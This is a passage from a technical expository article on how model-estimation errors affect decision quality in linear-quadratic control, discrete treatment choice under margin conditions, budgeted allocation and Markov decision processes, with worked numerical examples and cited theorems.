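where C depends on the system. The proof follows the error through the calculation. An error of size ε in the model changes P by an amount of order ε, which changes the gain by an amount of order ε. The cost is flat around the best gain, so the loss is of order ε². With N experiments, the gap is therefore typically of order 1/N.

Two years earlier, *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a more cautious method, which fits a model, estimates how large its errors could be, and designs a controller that limits the worst-case cost over all models within that range. The proven bound on the extra cost is proportional to ε, which is worse than ε² for small errors. But the bound holds for much larger errors, and the controller is certain to stabilise the true system if the error estimate is right.

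### A system with one state variable

The trade-off is easiest to see in the system x' = ax + u + noise, where the noise has variance 1, each step costs x² + u², and only a is unknown. The Riccati equation then has the solution

P = (a² + √(a⁴ + 4))/2,

the best gain is K = aP/(1 + P), and the optimal average cost is P itself. For a = 1 the optimal cost is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618.

If an engineer applies a different gain K̂, the state evolves as x' = (a − K̂)x + noise. The effect of each shock dies out only if the multiplier a − K̂ lies between −1 and 1. In that case the average of x² is 1/(1 − (a − K̂)²), and the exact gap is

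(1 + P)(K̂ − K)²/(1 − (a − K̂)²).

The numerator contains the squared error in the gain. The denominator depends on how close the controlled system is to instability, and the square law no longer holds when an error substantially changes the denominator.

For a = 1 that hardly happens. An estimate of 1.1 gives a gain of 0.703 and a loss of 0.021. An estimate of 1.2 gives a gain of 0.794 and a loss of 0.084, four times as much for twice the error. The expansion predicts a loss of 2.1 times the squared error, which is almost exactly right in both cases. Any estimate between 0 and about 2.35 keeps the system stable, although estimates near either end lead to very large losses.

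For a = 2 the system is strongly unstable without control, because any deviation doubles at every step. The optimal cost is 4.24, and the expansion predicts a loss of 7.2 times the squared error. Underestimates soon cost far more than this:

| Estimate of a | Multiplier a − K̂ | Loss predicted by the expansion | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
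| 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.08 |
| 1.6 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 2.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 8.90 |
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 2.60 | unbounded |

An estimate of 1.5 triples the cost, and at 1.4 the controller no longer stabilises the system. The threshold is √2, or about 1.414, where the plug-in gain equals 1. Overestimates are much safer because a controller designed for a more unstable system applies more control. An estimate of 2.5 loses 1.6, less than a fifth of the loss at 1.5.

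The threshold can be much closer to the truth when the objective penalises control heavily. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a = 1.05 in which squared input has a thousand times the weight of squared state. The optimal controller then does little more than keep the system stable. An estimate of 1.01, only 0.04 too low, leads to a gain of 0.0424, and the state still grows by about 0.8 per cent a step.

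### The size of the guaranteed region

Proofs of the square law have to exclude estimates beyond such a threshold, and they usually exclude many harmless ones too. The bound in the general theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only while its right-hand side is below the noise variance. For the one-variable system with a = 1, the constant in the bound is about 1.35 million, whereas the corresponding coefficient in the expansion is 2.1. The guarantee therefore covers errors of at most 0.0009, although the plug-in controller works well with errors of 0.2.

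Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, obtained a simpler bound, with noise of variance 1 and suitably scaled costs:

gap ≤ 142‖P‖⁸ · (‖Â − A‖² + ‖B̂ − B‖²),

where the errors are now the sums of squares of all the entries. For a = 1 the constant is about 6,700. Their theorem needs only a stabilisable system, meaning one that some controller can stabilise. The explicit bound of Mania and colleagues needs a controllable one, in which suitable inputs can move the state from anywhere to anywhere. The region where Simchowitz and Foster's bound applies also shrinks as a power of ‖P‖. Fujinami and colleagues use their result to guarantee stability within a radius of 1/(256‖P‖⁵). This is about 0.00035 for a = 1 and 0.000003 for a = 2, where the estimate can in fact be too low by almost 0.59. For the system with expensive control, the guaranteed radius is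 2 × 10⁻¹³.

The linear bound of Dean and colleagues covers errors of up to 0.076 in both coefficients when a = 1, nearly ninety times the largest error that the theorem of Mania and colleagues can cover. For errors of 0.01, it guarantees that the robust controller's cost is at most 28 per cent above the optimum. This guarantee is weak, but neither plug-in theorem gives any guarantee for errors of that size.

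In simulations by Dean and colleagues, plug-in controllers often made the system unstable, even with plenty of data, while the robust method found a stabilising controller after few observations. But plug-in control performed better when estimation errors were small enough, which the later theorem of Mania and colleagues explains.

### The minimum sample size

The stability threshold translates into a minimum sample size, which researchers call the burn-in time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) informally describes it as the smallest sample size for which a meaningful guarantee exists, so a theorem with a 1/n rate gives no meaningful guarantee for smaller samples.

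Suppose an engineer estimates a, whose true value is 2, by repeatedly starting the one-variable system at x = 1 with no input and averaging the next states. After n trials the estimate has a standard error of 1/√n, and the expansion gives an average loss of 7.2/n. The chance that the estimate falls below √2, which leaves the system unstable, is about 3 per cent with ten trials, about 0.1 per cent with 28, and about two in a billion with a hundred.

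If the noise is normal, the chance of instability is never zero, so the average gap is infinite for every n, and 7.2/n describes the loss only when the estimate is not extreme. Theorems for this problem avoid the infinite average by bounding the loss with probability 1 − δ once n passes a minimum. In the example, that minimum depends on δ but not on how small a loss the engineer wants. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes roughly 720 trials, and by then instability is no longer a practical concern. For a target of 1, the 1/n formula gives about seven trials, which leave a 6 per cent chance of instability.

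Tsiamis and colleagues find the same separation for a simpler task, estimating a stable multiplier a from one continuous record of x' = ax + noise. To reach accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ, the record must be longer than a constant times ln(1/δ), which is the burn-in, and also longer than a constant times (1 − a²)·ln(1/δ)/ε². They warn that the constants in such finite-sample results are typically large. Asymptotic formulas such as tr(HΣ)/(2n) are more accurate once the sample is large, but they don't give the sample size required.

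Unstable systems most need accurate control, but their parameters can be the easiest to estimate. Dean and colleagues observe that this is because unstable systems amplify the engineer's test inputs, while heavily damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate.

### Robust and randomised controllers

Fujinami and colleagues showed in 2025 that uncertainty-aware methods can reach a 1/N rate, as the plug-in controller does. Until then, engineers seemed to have to choose between the plug-in controller's fast rate and a robust controller's safety. They studied a robust controller that minimises the largest possible gap over a confidence region, instead of the largest possible cost. They also studied domain randomisation, which draws many models from a distribution around the estimate and chooses the controller with the lowest average cost across them. Roboticists use this technique to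 transfer controllers from simulation to real machines.

In the one-variable system, averaging over the plausible values of a can prevent the failure at a = 2. Suppose the estimate of a is 1.4 and the engineer considers all values from 0.7 to 2.1 equally likely. Averaging rules out the plug-in gain of 0.99, because any gain of 1.1 or less would leave some of the candidate systems on or beyond the edge of stability and make the average cost infinite. The gain with the lowest average cost is about 1.27. If the true value is 2, where the plug-in controller fails, the cost with this gain is about a third above the optimum. If the true value is 1.4, it is about 12 per cent above the optimum.

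Randomising over a wide range would keep costing something even with unlimited data. Fujinami and colleagues therefore draw the models from a confidence region that shrinks as data accumulate. The variance of the draws then falls like 1/N, and the extra loss has the same form as the loss from estimation. Their upper bounds compare as follows, with Σ standing for the inverse Fisher information of one experiment, d for the number of unknown parameters, and constants omitted:

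| Method | Leading term of the gap | Factor in the minimum sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | tr(HΣ)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust | d‖HΣ‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomisation | tr(HΣ)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ · max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ |

Here r is the radius within which the plug-in controller for one system in any set of candidates stabilises all the others. For the one-variable system with a = 2, ‖P‖¹⁰ is about 1.9 million and ‖P‖⁴ about 320. The term 1/r² can be as large as ‖P‖¹⁰, but Fujinami and colleagues find it is often much smaller. These minimum sample sizes are all sufficient but not necessary, so a large factor can reflect a loose proof rather than a real weakness.

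The robust controller's leading term is never smaller than tr(HΣ)/N, and it can be up to d times larger if nearly all the loss comes from one combination of parameters. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that the difference is real, because a worst-case controller is designed for errors in the most damaging direction, but they have no lower bound to prove it.

Domain randomisation has a larger proven minimum sample size than the plug-in controller, but in simulations it stabilised the system with fewer experiments. Robust control also needed fewer experiments than plug-in control. These simulations used a slightly unstable system with three state variables and were repeated with 500 random seeds. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the plug-in controller. It also did better than plug-in control with little data on a simulated pendulum,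 a nonlinear system.

### Learning while operating

The square law matters even more when a controller has to learn the parameters while it operates. Suppose an engineer adds random noise of variance v to the inputs for T steps so that the data remain informative. The noise adds about vT to the total loss, and the parameter error falls to about 1/√(vT). If the loss per step from parameter error is proportional to the error, the total loss is smallest at v ≈ T^(−1/3) and grows like T^(2/3). If it is proportional to the squared error, the engineer can use less noise, v ≈ T^(−1/2), and the total grows like √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the total loss is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Mania and colleagues used this argument to show that simple plug-in control with added noise achieves the √T rate.

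Simchowitz and Foster proved that no method can improve on √T in general when both A and B are unknown. A controller that always applies u = −Kx produces data that depend only on A − BK. With a gain of 1.6, for example, a system with coefficients a = 2 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 2.16 and b = 1.1, because a − 1.6b is 0.4 in both cases. To tell them apart, the engineer has to depart from the apparently best policy, and every departure adds to the loss.

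*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies when this extra loss disappears and extends the analysis to nonlinear systems. It considers repeated tasks of fixed length in which the next state is a smooth function of the current state, the input and an unknown parameter. If data from the optimal policy are enough to identify the parameter, then data from nearby policies are informative too, so after an initial period of exploration the learner can apply plug-in policies without adding noise. The squared error after t tasks falls like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over N tasks grows like ln N, so the total loss grows only as a power of ln N. For linear systems, the condition holds if B is known, or if A is known and the optimal gain has full row rank.

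The smoothness requirements are similar to those of the original expansion. The dynamics must be four times differentiable in the input and the parameter, and the plug-in policy must be three times differentiable near the true parameter. The policy condition holds if the optimal policy is unique and the cost curves upwards in every direction around it. Wang and colleagues also assume that costs stay bounded for parameters near the true value, which rules out failures like the one at a = 2.

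### When the state is not fully visible

Many controllers receive only noisy measurements of the state. Mania and colleagues proved that the loss is still proportional to ε² in this case if the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) analyses a robust controller for the same problem, which guarantees stability but has a loss proportional to the model error rather than its square.

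For nonlinear systems with hidden states, the bound of Bozkurt and colleagues mentioned earlier is proportional to the error in the estimated state, not to its square. Let η be the largest average distance between the controller's estimate of the state and the true state after any history of measurements. If costs and dynamics satisfy Lipschitz conditions, the mistaken state changes each step's cost by at most a constant times η, and its effect on future costs has a similar limit. The bound adds these effects over the remaining steps and doubles the total. It stays positive however many calibration samples the engineer has, because η comes from noise in the measurements the controller makes as it runs.

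## Choosing among a few options: the margin sets the rate

The square law applies when a small change in the estimate leads to a small change in the decision. But a doctor choosing between two drugs, or a shop choosing between two suppliers, cannot adjust the decision slightly. A small estimation error usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the decision-maker loses nothing. If the error is large enough to reverse the ranking of the options, the decision-maker loses the whole difference in value between them.

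The second-order expansion doesn't help when there are only a few options, because it depends on the rate at which the best decision changes with θ, which is zero except at a tie, where it is undefined. The loss depends instead on how often the estimate falls on the wrong side of the tie and how much is lost when it does.

### Two options

Let μ be the true value of option B minus that of option A. Suppose that n samples give an estimate μ̂ that follows a normal distribution around μ with standard error s = σ/√n. The plug-in policy picks B when μ̂ is positive and A otherwise. It makes a mistake when μ̂ and μ have opposite signs, which happens with probability Φ(−|μ|/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Each mistake costs |μ|, so

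average gap = |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/s).

This formula gives the average gap of 0.012 in the earlier example, which had success rates of 0.50 and 0.55 and 100 trials of each option. With 10,000 trials of each, the chance of choosing the worse option is less than one in a trillion. For any fixed μ other than zero, the gap shrinks roughly like exp(−nμ²/(2σ²)), which is faster than any power of n.

An analyst who does not know μ cannot rely on this. A larger |μ| makes mistakes rarer but increases the loss from each one, so the average gap is largest at an intermediate value, when |μ| is about 0.75s. The chance of a mistake is then about 23 per cent, and the average gap is about 0.17s, or 0.17σ/√n. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.01 when σ = 1, the analyst needs (0.17/0.01)² = 289 samples. The example with 100 trials of each option is close to the worst case, because 0.75s is 0.053 and the true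 difference is 0.05.

The hardest difference between options shrinks as the sample grows, from 0.044 with 289 samples to 0.0044 with 28,900. Because the hardest problem changes with the sample size, the gap can shrink exponentially in every fixed problem while the worst case over all problems shrinks only like 1/√n.

### Why no method beats 1/√n in the worst case

Suppose an analyst knows that the difference is either +t or −t, with equal probability. The best rule picks the sign that makes the observed data more probable. With normal data, that is the sign of μ̂, which the plug-in policy also follows, and the chance of a mistake is Φ(−t/s). Every rule therefore loses at least t·Φ(−t/s) on average over the two cases, so its gap is at least that large in one of them.

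Setting t = 0.75s gives a lower bound of 0.17s, which equals the plug-in policy's worst case. The plug-in policy is therefore minimax, meaning no rule has a smaller worst-case average gap. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) gives this proof for experiments that test two options on part of a population and then roll one out to the rest. The argument still holds with more data, because t shrinks along with s and the two cases stay equally hard to tell apart.

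The plug-in policy is not the best rule if large losses matter disproportionately. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) scores rules by their average squared gap. Under this score, the best rule treats only part of the population when μ̂ is close to zero, and the treated share rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as μ̂ increases. With σ = 1, this rule needs about 1,200 samples to bring the square root of its worst-case score down to 0.01, while the plug-in policy, which treats everyone or no one, needs about 1,660. For both, this square root shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

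### Many groups with weak signals

A company that runs a large experiment may want to choose separately for each of K groups of users. If group k has a share p_k of the users, a true difference μ_k and a standard error s_k, the two-option losses add up:

average gap = Σ p_k |μ_k| Φ(−|μ_k|/s_k).

Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* for differences no larger than a fixed multiple of their standard errors. If that multiple is at least 0.75, the worst-case gap is again 0.17 times the largest standard error, however many groups there are. The plug-in policy is again minimax, even among rules that combine data across groups.

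The proof of the lower bound sets the difference between the two options in each of K groups to +t or −t by an independent coin flip. Data from one group then contain no information about the sign in another, so the analyst faces K separate two-option problems. Dividing a fixed number of users into four times as many equal groups doubles each group's standard error and the worst-case gap.

Real groups usually have something in common. If differences vary smoothly with users' characteristics, an analyst can also use data from similar groups to estimate each group's difference. Koch and colleagues prove that with two characteristics, differences that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, and a fixed number of users per group, the worst-case gap falls at the rate K^(−1/4), and that no method improves on this rate.

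One simulation used 100 groups on a ten-by-ten grid, with no difference larger than 0.39 standard errors. The plug-in policy that used each group's estimate on its own chose wrongly in 45 per cent of groups and achieved 14 per cent of the possible gain over treating everyone alike. Smoothing the estimates across neighbouring groups raised the share of the gain achieved to 46 per cent. The smoothed policy is still a plug-in policy, since it treats a group whenever its estimated difference is positive, but it uses better estimates.

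Koch and colleagues then applied the method to two Netflix experiments with about 20 million and 15 million users, divided into 100 groups by predicted engagement and length of subscription. Smoothed policies significantly raised engagement compared with treating everyone or no one. The reported gains are for the best of four types of smoothing in each experiment, so they may be slightly overstated.

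### Averaging over situations

The worst case needs every situation to have the hardest possible difference, but in most populations the differences are spread out. Let f be the density of the true difference u across situations, and suppose that each estimate has standard error s. The average gap is the integral of |u|·Φ(−|u|/s)·f(u) over all u. Only differences within a few standard errors of zero contribute much, and over such a narrow range f(u) is close to f(0). Substituting u = st gives

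average gap ≈ f(0)s² ∫ |t| Φ(−|t|) dt = f(0)σ²/(2n),

because the integral equals ½. The share of situations where a mistake is likely shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the cost of a mistake there. Their product is a fast rate. The errors can be correlated across situations, as they are when one fitted model covers all of them, because correlation does not change the average.

The table compares three cases with σ = 1. In the second column, the true difference is always 0.1. In the third, it varies across situations and is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

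| Samples | Difference always 0.1 | Differences spread around zero | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00008 | 0.0019 | 0.0054 |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.00020 | 0.0017 |

With 100 samples, the standard error is as large as the spread of the differences, and the three gaps are similar. The formula f(0)σ²/(2n) then gives 0.020 for the spread-out case, which is much too high, but with 1,000 samples its result is within 8 per cent of the exact value.

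So the loss is again proportional to the squared error, although no individual decision changes smoothly. The density of situations near a tie takes the place of the cost's curvature in the continuous case. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves this for linear programmes, in which costs are linear and the permitted decisions form a region with flat faces. Whatever the costs, at least one corner of the region is optimal. As the costs change, the best decision stays at one corner until it ties with a neighbouring corner, and then it jumps.

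Let q be the true cost vector, p(q) its density across situations, and e(q) the estimation error. For two neighbouring corners that differ by the vector d, the contribution to the average gap is approximately half the integral of

p(q) · (dᵀe(q))² / ‖d‖

over all the cost vectors at which the two corners tie for best. Adding up the pairs gives the whole gap. The factor dᵀe(q) is the error in the cost difference between the two corners. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues checked the result by simulation on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube. The gap grew as the error to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the predicted 2, but the fit worsened for larger errors.

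### The margin condition

Researchers describe how common near-ties are with the margin condition. Let Δ(x) be the margin in situation x, the difference in value between the best option and the next best. The condition requires constants C and α ≥ 0 such that

P(0 < Δ(X) ≤ δ) ≤ Cδ^α for every δ > 0.

A larger α means fewer near-ties. The condition always holds with α = 0, and it holds with α = 1 when the density of the margin is bounded, as in the spread-out case above. It holds for every α if no margin lies between zero and some fixed positive number. Exact ties do not count, since either choice is then equally good.

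Under this condition, the plug-in policy's gap is of order

n^(−(1+α)/2),

provided that large estimation errors are sufficiently rare in each situation. This gives 1/√n for α = 0 and 1/n for α = 1. When α = 2, halving the gap takes only about 1.6 times the data.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, proved this for two-class classification. A plug-in classifier estimates the probability that a case belongs to class 1 and predicts class 1 if the estimate is at least one half. They also disproved two conjectures from earlier work: that no classifier could improve on the rate 1/n, and that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than classifiers chosen for their low error rate on the data.

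Their proof groups cases by margin, starting from δ = 1/√n, the typical size of the estimation error. Cases with a margin below δ make up a share of at most Cδ^α and lose at most δ each, so their total loss is at most of order δ^(1+α), the claimed rate. The remaining cases are split into bands with margins between δ and 2δ, between 2δ and 4δ, and so on. From one band to the next, the possible loss per case doubles and the limit on the share of cases rises by a factor of 2^α. But a mistake in a band requires an estimation error comparable to its margin, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the square of the margin. The sum over all bands is therefore of the same order as the first term.

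Rates faster than 1/n are possible but rare. If the probability of class 1 varies smoothly and crosses one half somewhere inside the population, where cases are plentiful, some cases always lie near the boundary. Audibert and Tsybakov show that α then cannot exceed 1. In their example of a faster rate, the probability touches one half at a single point without crossing it, so the same class is the best prediction everywhere. The gap can also shrink exponentially if a region with no cases separates those where one class is more likely from those where the other is.

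The rate also worsens when the analyst does not know the form of the model and must estimate a general smooth function of d features. If the function has β derivatives, the gap is of order n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). For α = 1 and β = 2, this is n^(−0.8) with one feature, n^(−0.5) with four and about n^(−0.29) with ten. The margin condition still helps, but with many features the rate is slow unless the function is very smooth. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that no classifier can achieve a better rate in general when αβ ≤ d.

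### Plug-in policies against direct optimisation

Hu and colleagues extended the rate n^(−(1+α)/2) from classification to linear programmes whose costs depend on observed features. Here the margin is the difference in expected cost between the best and second-best corners. They compared the plug-in policy with direct optimisation, which picks the candidate model whose decisions would have cost least on past data.

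Direct optimisation targets the cost itself rather than the accuracy of the predictions, but its proven rate, ignoring logarithms, is only n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). For α = 1 this is n^(−2/3), so cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 32 times the data, compared with 10 times for the plug-in policy. Methods that assume only that the best policy is among the candidates cannot avoid this slower rate. A plug-in policy can do better because it also assumes a form for the cost model, and the comparison holds only if that form is correct.

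In the earlier example with an unknown switching point, where decision z has expected cost xz, the gap shrinks faster with sample size under the plug-in policy than under direct optimisation. The density formula reproduces the plug-in policy's expected gap of σ²/(2n), because the two extreme decisions differ in value by 2x, which has density ¼ at zero, and the standard error of the estimated difference is 2σ/√n. Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On logarithmic axes, the fitted slope of the gap against sample size was −1.02 for the plug-in policy and −0.669 for direct optimisation, close to the theoretical −1 and −2/3.

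Direct optimisation is slower here because it cannot distinguish switching points that lie between the same two neighbouring observed values of x, as they would all have given the same past decisions, whereas the plug-in estimate uses the size of every recorded cost. Without noise, the plug-in policy finds the switching point exactly from a single observation, while direct optimisation still has an average gap of about 4/n².

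Hu and colleagues also tested a more realistic problem, finding the lowest-cost route across a five-by-five grid with 40 edges. The expected cost of each edge was a polynomial in five features, with a constant and 31 other terms, and random noise changed each actual cost by up to 25 per cent. They trained on between 50 and 1,000 observations, repeating each size 50 times, and measured the gap as a fraction of the lowest achievable cost. Exact direct optimisation was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+, a tractable substitute that Elmachtoub and Grigas had developed.

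The plug-in policy performed better than SPO+ when both methods used the correct polynomial terms. It also had a smaller gap than SPO+ with a flexible kernel model, which can approximate the polynomial closely without being given its form. That smaller gap approached zero and was only slightly larger than the plug-in policy's gap with the correct model. SPO+ performed better when both methods used a linear model that left out the interactions between features. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar reversal for nonlinear problems when the assumed model is wrong.

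Direct methods can reach fast rates in some settings. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves fast rates for learners that see only the outcome of the option they chose. The result does not need a correct cost model, but it does need a condition that generalises the margin condition. Regret is measured against the best policy in a given class.

### Choosing under a budget

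A decision-maker can often treat only a limited number of cases. A school authority with money for 20 tutoring programmes will want to place them in the schools that benefit most. The boundary is then the benefit at the 20th-ranked school, which the authority also has to estimate.

In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) study how many samples are enough to achieve a fraction 1 − ε of the greatest possible benefit when there are M groups. Estimating every group's benefit to within ε takes about M/ε² samples, but finding a near-optimal allocation usually takes only about M/ε. For 50 groups and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the allocation takes 1,000 samples instead of 20,000.

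The estimate of each benefit is accurate only to within about √ε. Groups further than this from the cut-off are easy to place on the correct side. If the benefits do not cluster, a share of about √ε of the groups lies within that distance, and misplacing one of them loses at most about √ε, so the total loss is of order ε, by the same calculation as for α = 1. The approach fails if many groups cluster around the cut-off, too close for rough estimates to separate them but far enough apart for mistakes to matter. Slightly raising or lowering the budget can then move the cut-off to where fewer groups lie near it.

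Casacuberta and Hardt tested the method on five randomised trials in education, economic development, labour economics and healthcare. They treated the estimates from each full trial as the truth, then drew smaller samples from that trial. In all five, they found near-optimal allocations with fewer samples than their bound requires. However, the full-trial estimates contain noise, which tends to spread the groups' estimates apart and may make the allocation look easier than it is.

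Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, consider a budget for giving people advice, such as an AI model's prediction, before they make a decision. Advice can help in some cases and mislead in others. The best policy gives it in the cases with the largest expected benefit, up to a share B of all cases, and never where the expected benefit is negative. The plug-in policy applies the same rule to estimated benefits, so both the benefits and the threshold contain errors. If the two policies give advice in shares B* and B̂ of cases, then

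gap ≤ √(B* + B̂) × root-mean-square error of the estimated benefits.

The proof first obtains a tighter bound that depends only on cases where the two policies disagree. Errors in cases that both policies select, or that both leave out, cause no loss. If each policy selects 30 per cent of cases and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the bound above is 0.077. If the policies disagree in only 4 per cent of cases, the tighter bound is at most 0.02.

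The tighter version also gives a square law. Suppose every estimated benefit is within e of its true value. The estimated threshold is then also within e of the true threshold, so the policies can disagree only in cases whose true benefit is within 2e of the true threshold. If the density of benefits there is at most f, these cases make up a share of at most 4ef, and the gap is at most 4fe².

If every estimated benefit is off by the same amount, the error does no harm while the budget limits how many cases receive advice, because the threshold shifts by that amount too. With a larger budget the threshold is zero, and overestimating every benefit leads the policy to give advice where it does harm. Giacchetta and colleagues saw losses of this kind when people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. Accuracy was about 79 per cent without advice and 76 per cent when everyone received it.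 The plug-in policy reached about 81 per cent with a budget of 30 per cent of cases. With budgets of 70 per cent or more, its threshold was zero and it was slightly less accurate than giving no advice, although the difference was within the margin of error.

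## Decisions in sequence: how the horizon multiplies the error

A doctor who adjusts a treatment every month, or a warehouse manager who reorders stock every day, makes choices that affect later ones. An error in the estimated dynamics then adds to the loss at every step. In linear-quadratic control, the loss is still proportional to the squared error for small errors. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of the horizon in the worst case.

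### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the starting state, r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon or horizon H, which is unrelated to the task Hessian. Discounting has the same effect as a process that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step and so lasts H steps on average. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100, and no policy can be worth more than 100.

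The unknown parameters are the S × K transition probabilities, where S is the number of states and K is the number of state-action pairs. Most analyses assume that the data come from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the analyst chooses. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, point out that this assumption separates the difficulty of planning from the difficulty of exploring. Records from a system in operation, by contrast, might contain hardly any data on some pairs.

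The analyst draws N next states for each of the K state-action pairs, KN samples in total, and sets the estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) to the share of draws from (s, a) that landed in s′. The plug-in policy is the best policy for P̂. The theorems usually treat the rewards as known, because estimating them takes only about KH²/ε² extra samples to reach accuracy ε.

### A loop that pays 1 per step

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and keeps running with probability p after each one. Once it stops, it earns nothing more. With discount factor γ, its value satisfies V = 1 + γpV, so V = 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.99, this is 33.6 for p = 0.98 and 50.3 for p = 0.99. Raising p by one percentage point increases the value by half because the machine faces the same risk of stopping at every step.

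Now suppose the owner can sell the machine for 42. If p is 0.99 but the estimate is 0.98, the plug-in policy is to sell, which loses 8.3. A hundred trials are too few to rule out this mistake, because the estimate of p then has a standard error of about 0.01. Near p = 0.99, the value of keeping the machine changes about 2,500 times as fast as p, so after N trials the standard error of the estimated value is roughly 249/√N. Reducing it to 1 takes about 62,000 trials.

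### Following a one-step error

For a fixed policy, let P(s′ | s) be the transition probability under the action the policy picks in s. The Bellman equation states that the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

The estimated value V̂ satisfies the same equation with P̂ in place of P. Subtracting the two equations and rearranging gives

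V̂(s) − V(s) = g(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)],

where g(s) = γ Σ [P̂(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)] V̂(s′).

The term g(s) is the error from using the wrong probabilities for a single transition. The equation for V̂ − V is itself a Bellman equation, with g as the reward. The evaluation error is therefore the discounted total of the one-step errors along a path that follows the true dynamics:

V̂(s) − V(s) = E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + γ²g(s₂) + …].

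Researchers call this the simulation lemma, and Agarwal and colleagues prove it in matrix form. In the loop, with a true p of 0.99 and an estimate of 0.98, each visit contributes −0.99 × 0.01 × 33.6 = −0.33 to the error. The discounted number of visits is 50.3, so the total error is −16.7, which is exactly the difference between the two values.

Suppose that for every pair, the estimated probability of any event is within η of the truth. Since V̂ lies between 0 and H, no one-step error exceeds γηH. Adding them up over the horizon gives an evaluation error of at most γηH², and the first bound then gives

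gap ≤ 2γηH².

One factor of H comes from the value at stake in a single transition, and the other from the number of transitions. For the loop, the resulting bound on the evaluation error is 99, about six times the actual error.

Estimating a whole distribution over S next states to within η takes about S/η² samples per pair, which leads to a total of about KSH⁴/ε². But planning uses only the average value of the next state, not all S probabilities separately. The optimal value function V* does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average, with a union bound over the K pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated optimal values is at most

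γH²√(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)).

The number of states has disappeared except through the logarithm of K, but N still has to grow like H⁴/ε².

### Why the worst case cannot happen at every step

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, which is H, while Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of V(s′) over the possible next states. Bernstein's inequality limits the error in an average of N draws to about σ/√N plus a smaller term of order H/N. σ can be as large as H/2 at a single state-action pair, but not at every step of a trajectory.

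Each transition brings a surprise, the difference between the value of the state reached and the value expected beforehand. Given everything that has happened so far, the next surprise averages zero, so surprises at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the total reward:

E[γ²σ²(s₀) + γ⁴σ²(s₁) + …] = Var(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The total reward lies between 0 and H, so the right-hand side is at most H²/4. For H = 100 that is 2,500. If the variance took its largest possible value at every step, the left-hand side would be about 123,000.

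Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove the identity by showing that the variance of the total reward obeys its own Bellman equation, with the one-step variance as the reward. The evaluation error depends on the sum of the standard deviations rather than the variances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most of order √(H × H²) = H^1.5. Agarwal and colleagues obtain a bound of √2·H^1.5. For H = 100 this is 1,414, whereas assuming the worst case at every step would give 5,000. In the loop, σ is 5 at each of the 50.3 discounted visits, so the sum is 251.

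The evaluation error is therefore of order H^1.5/√N, so N has to grow like H³/ε² instead of H⁴/ε². This matters most for long horizons. Suppose there are K = 1,000 pairs, H = 100, and the analyst wants the optimal values to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. The Hoeffding bound above then requires about 2.1 billion samples per pair, while the theorem of Azar and colleagues, with its explicit constants, requires 3.4 billion. Their bound is smaller only when the horizon exceeds about 160. Both sample sizes are far larger than the roughly 250,000 trials the loop needs for a standard error of 0.5.

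### From good values to a good policy

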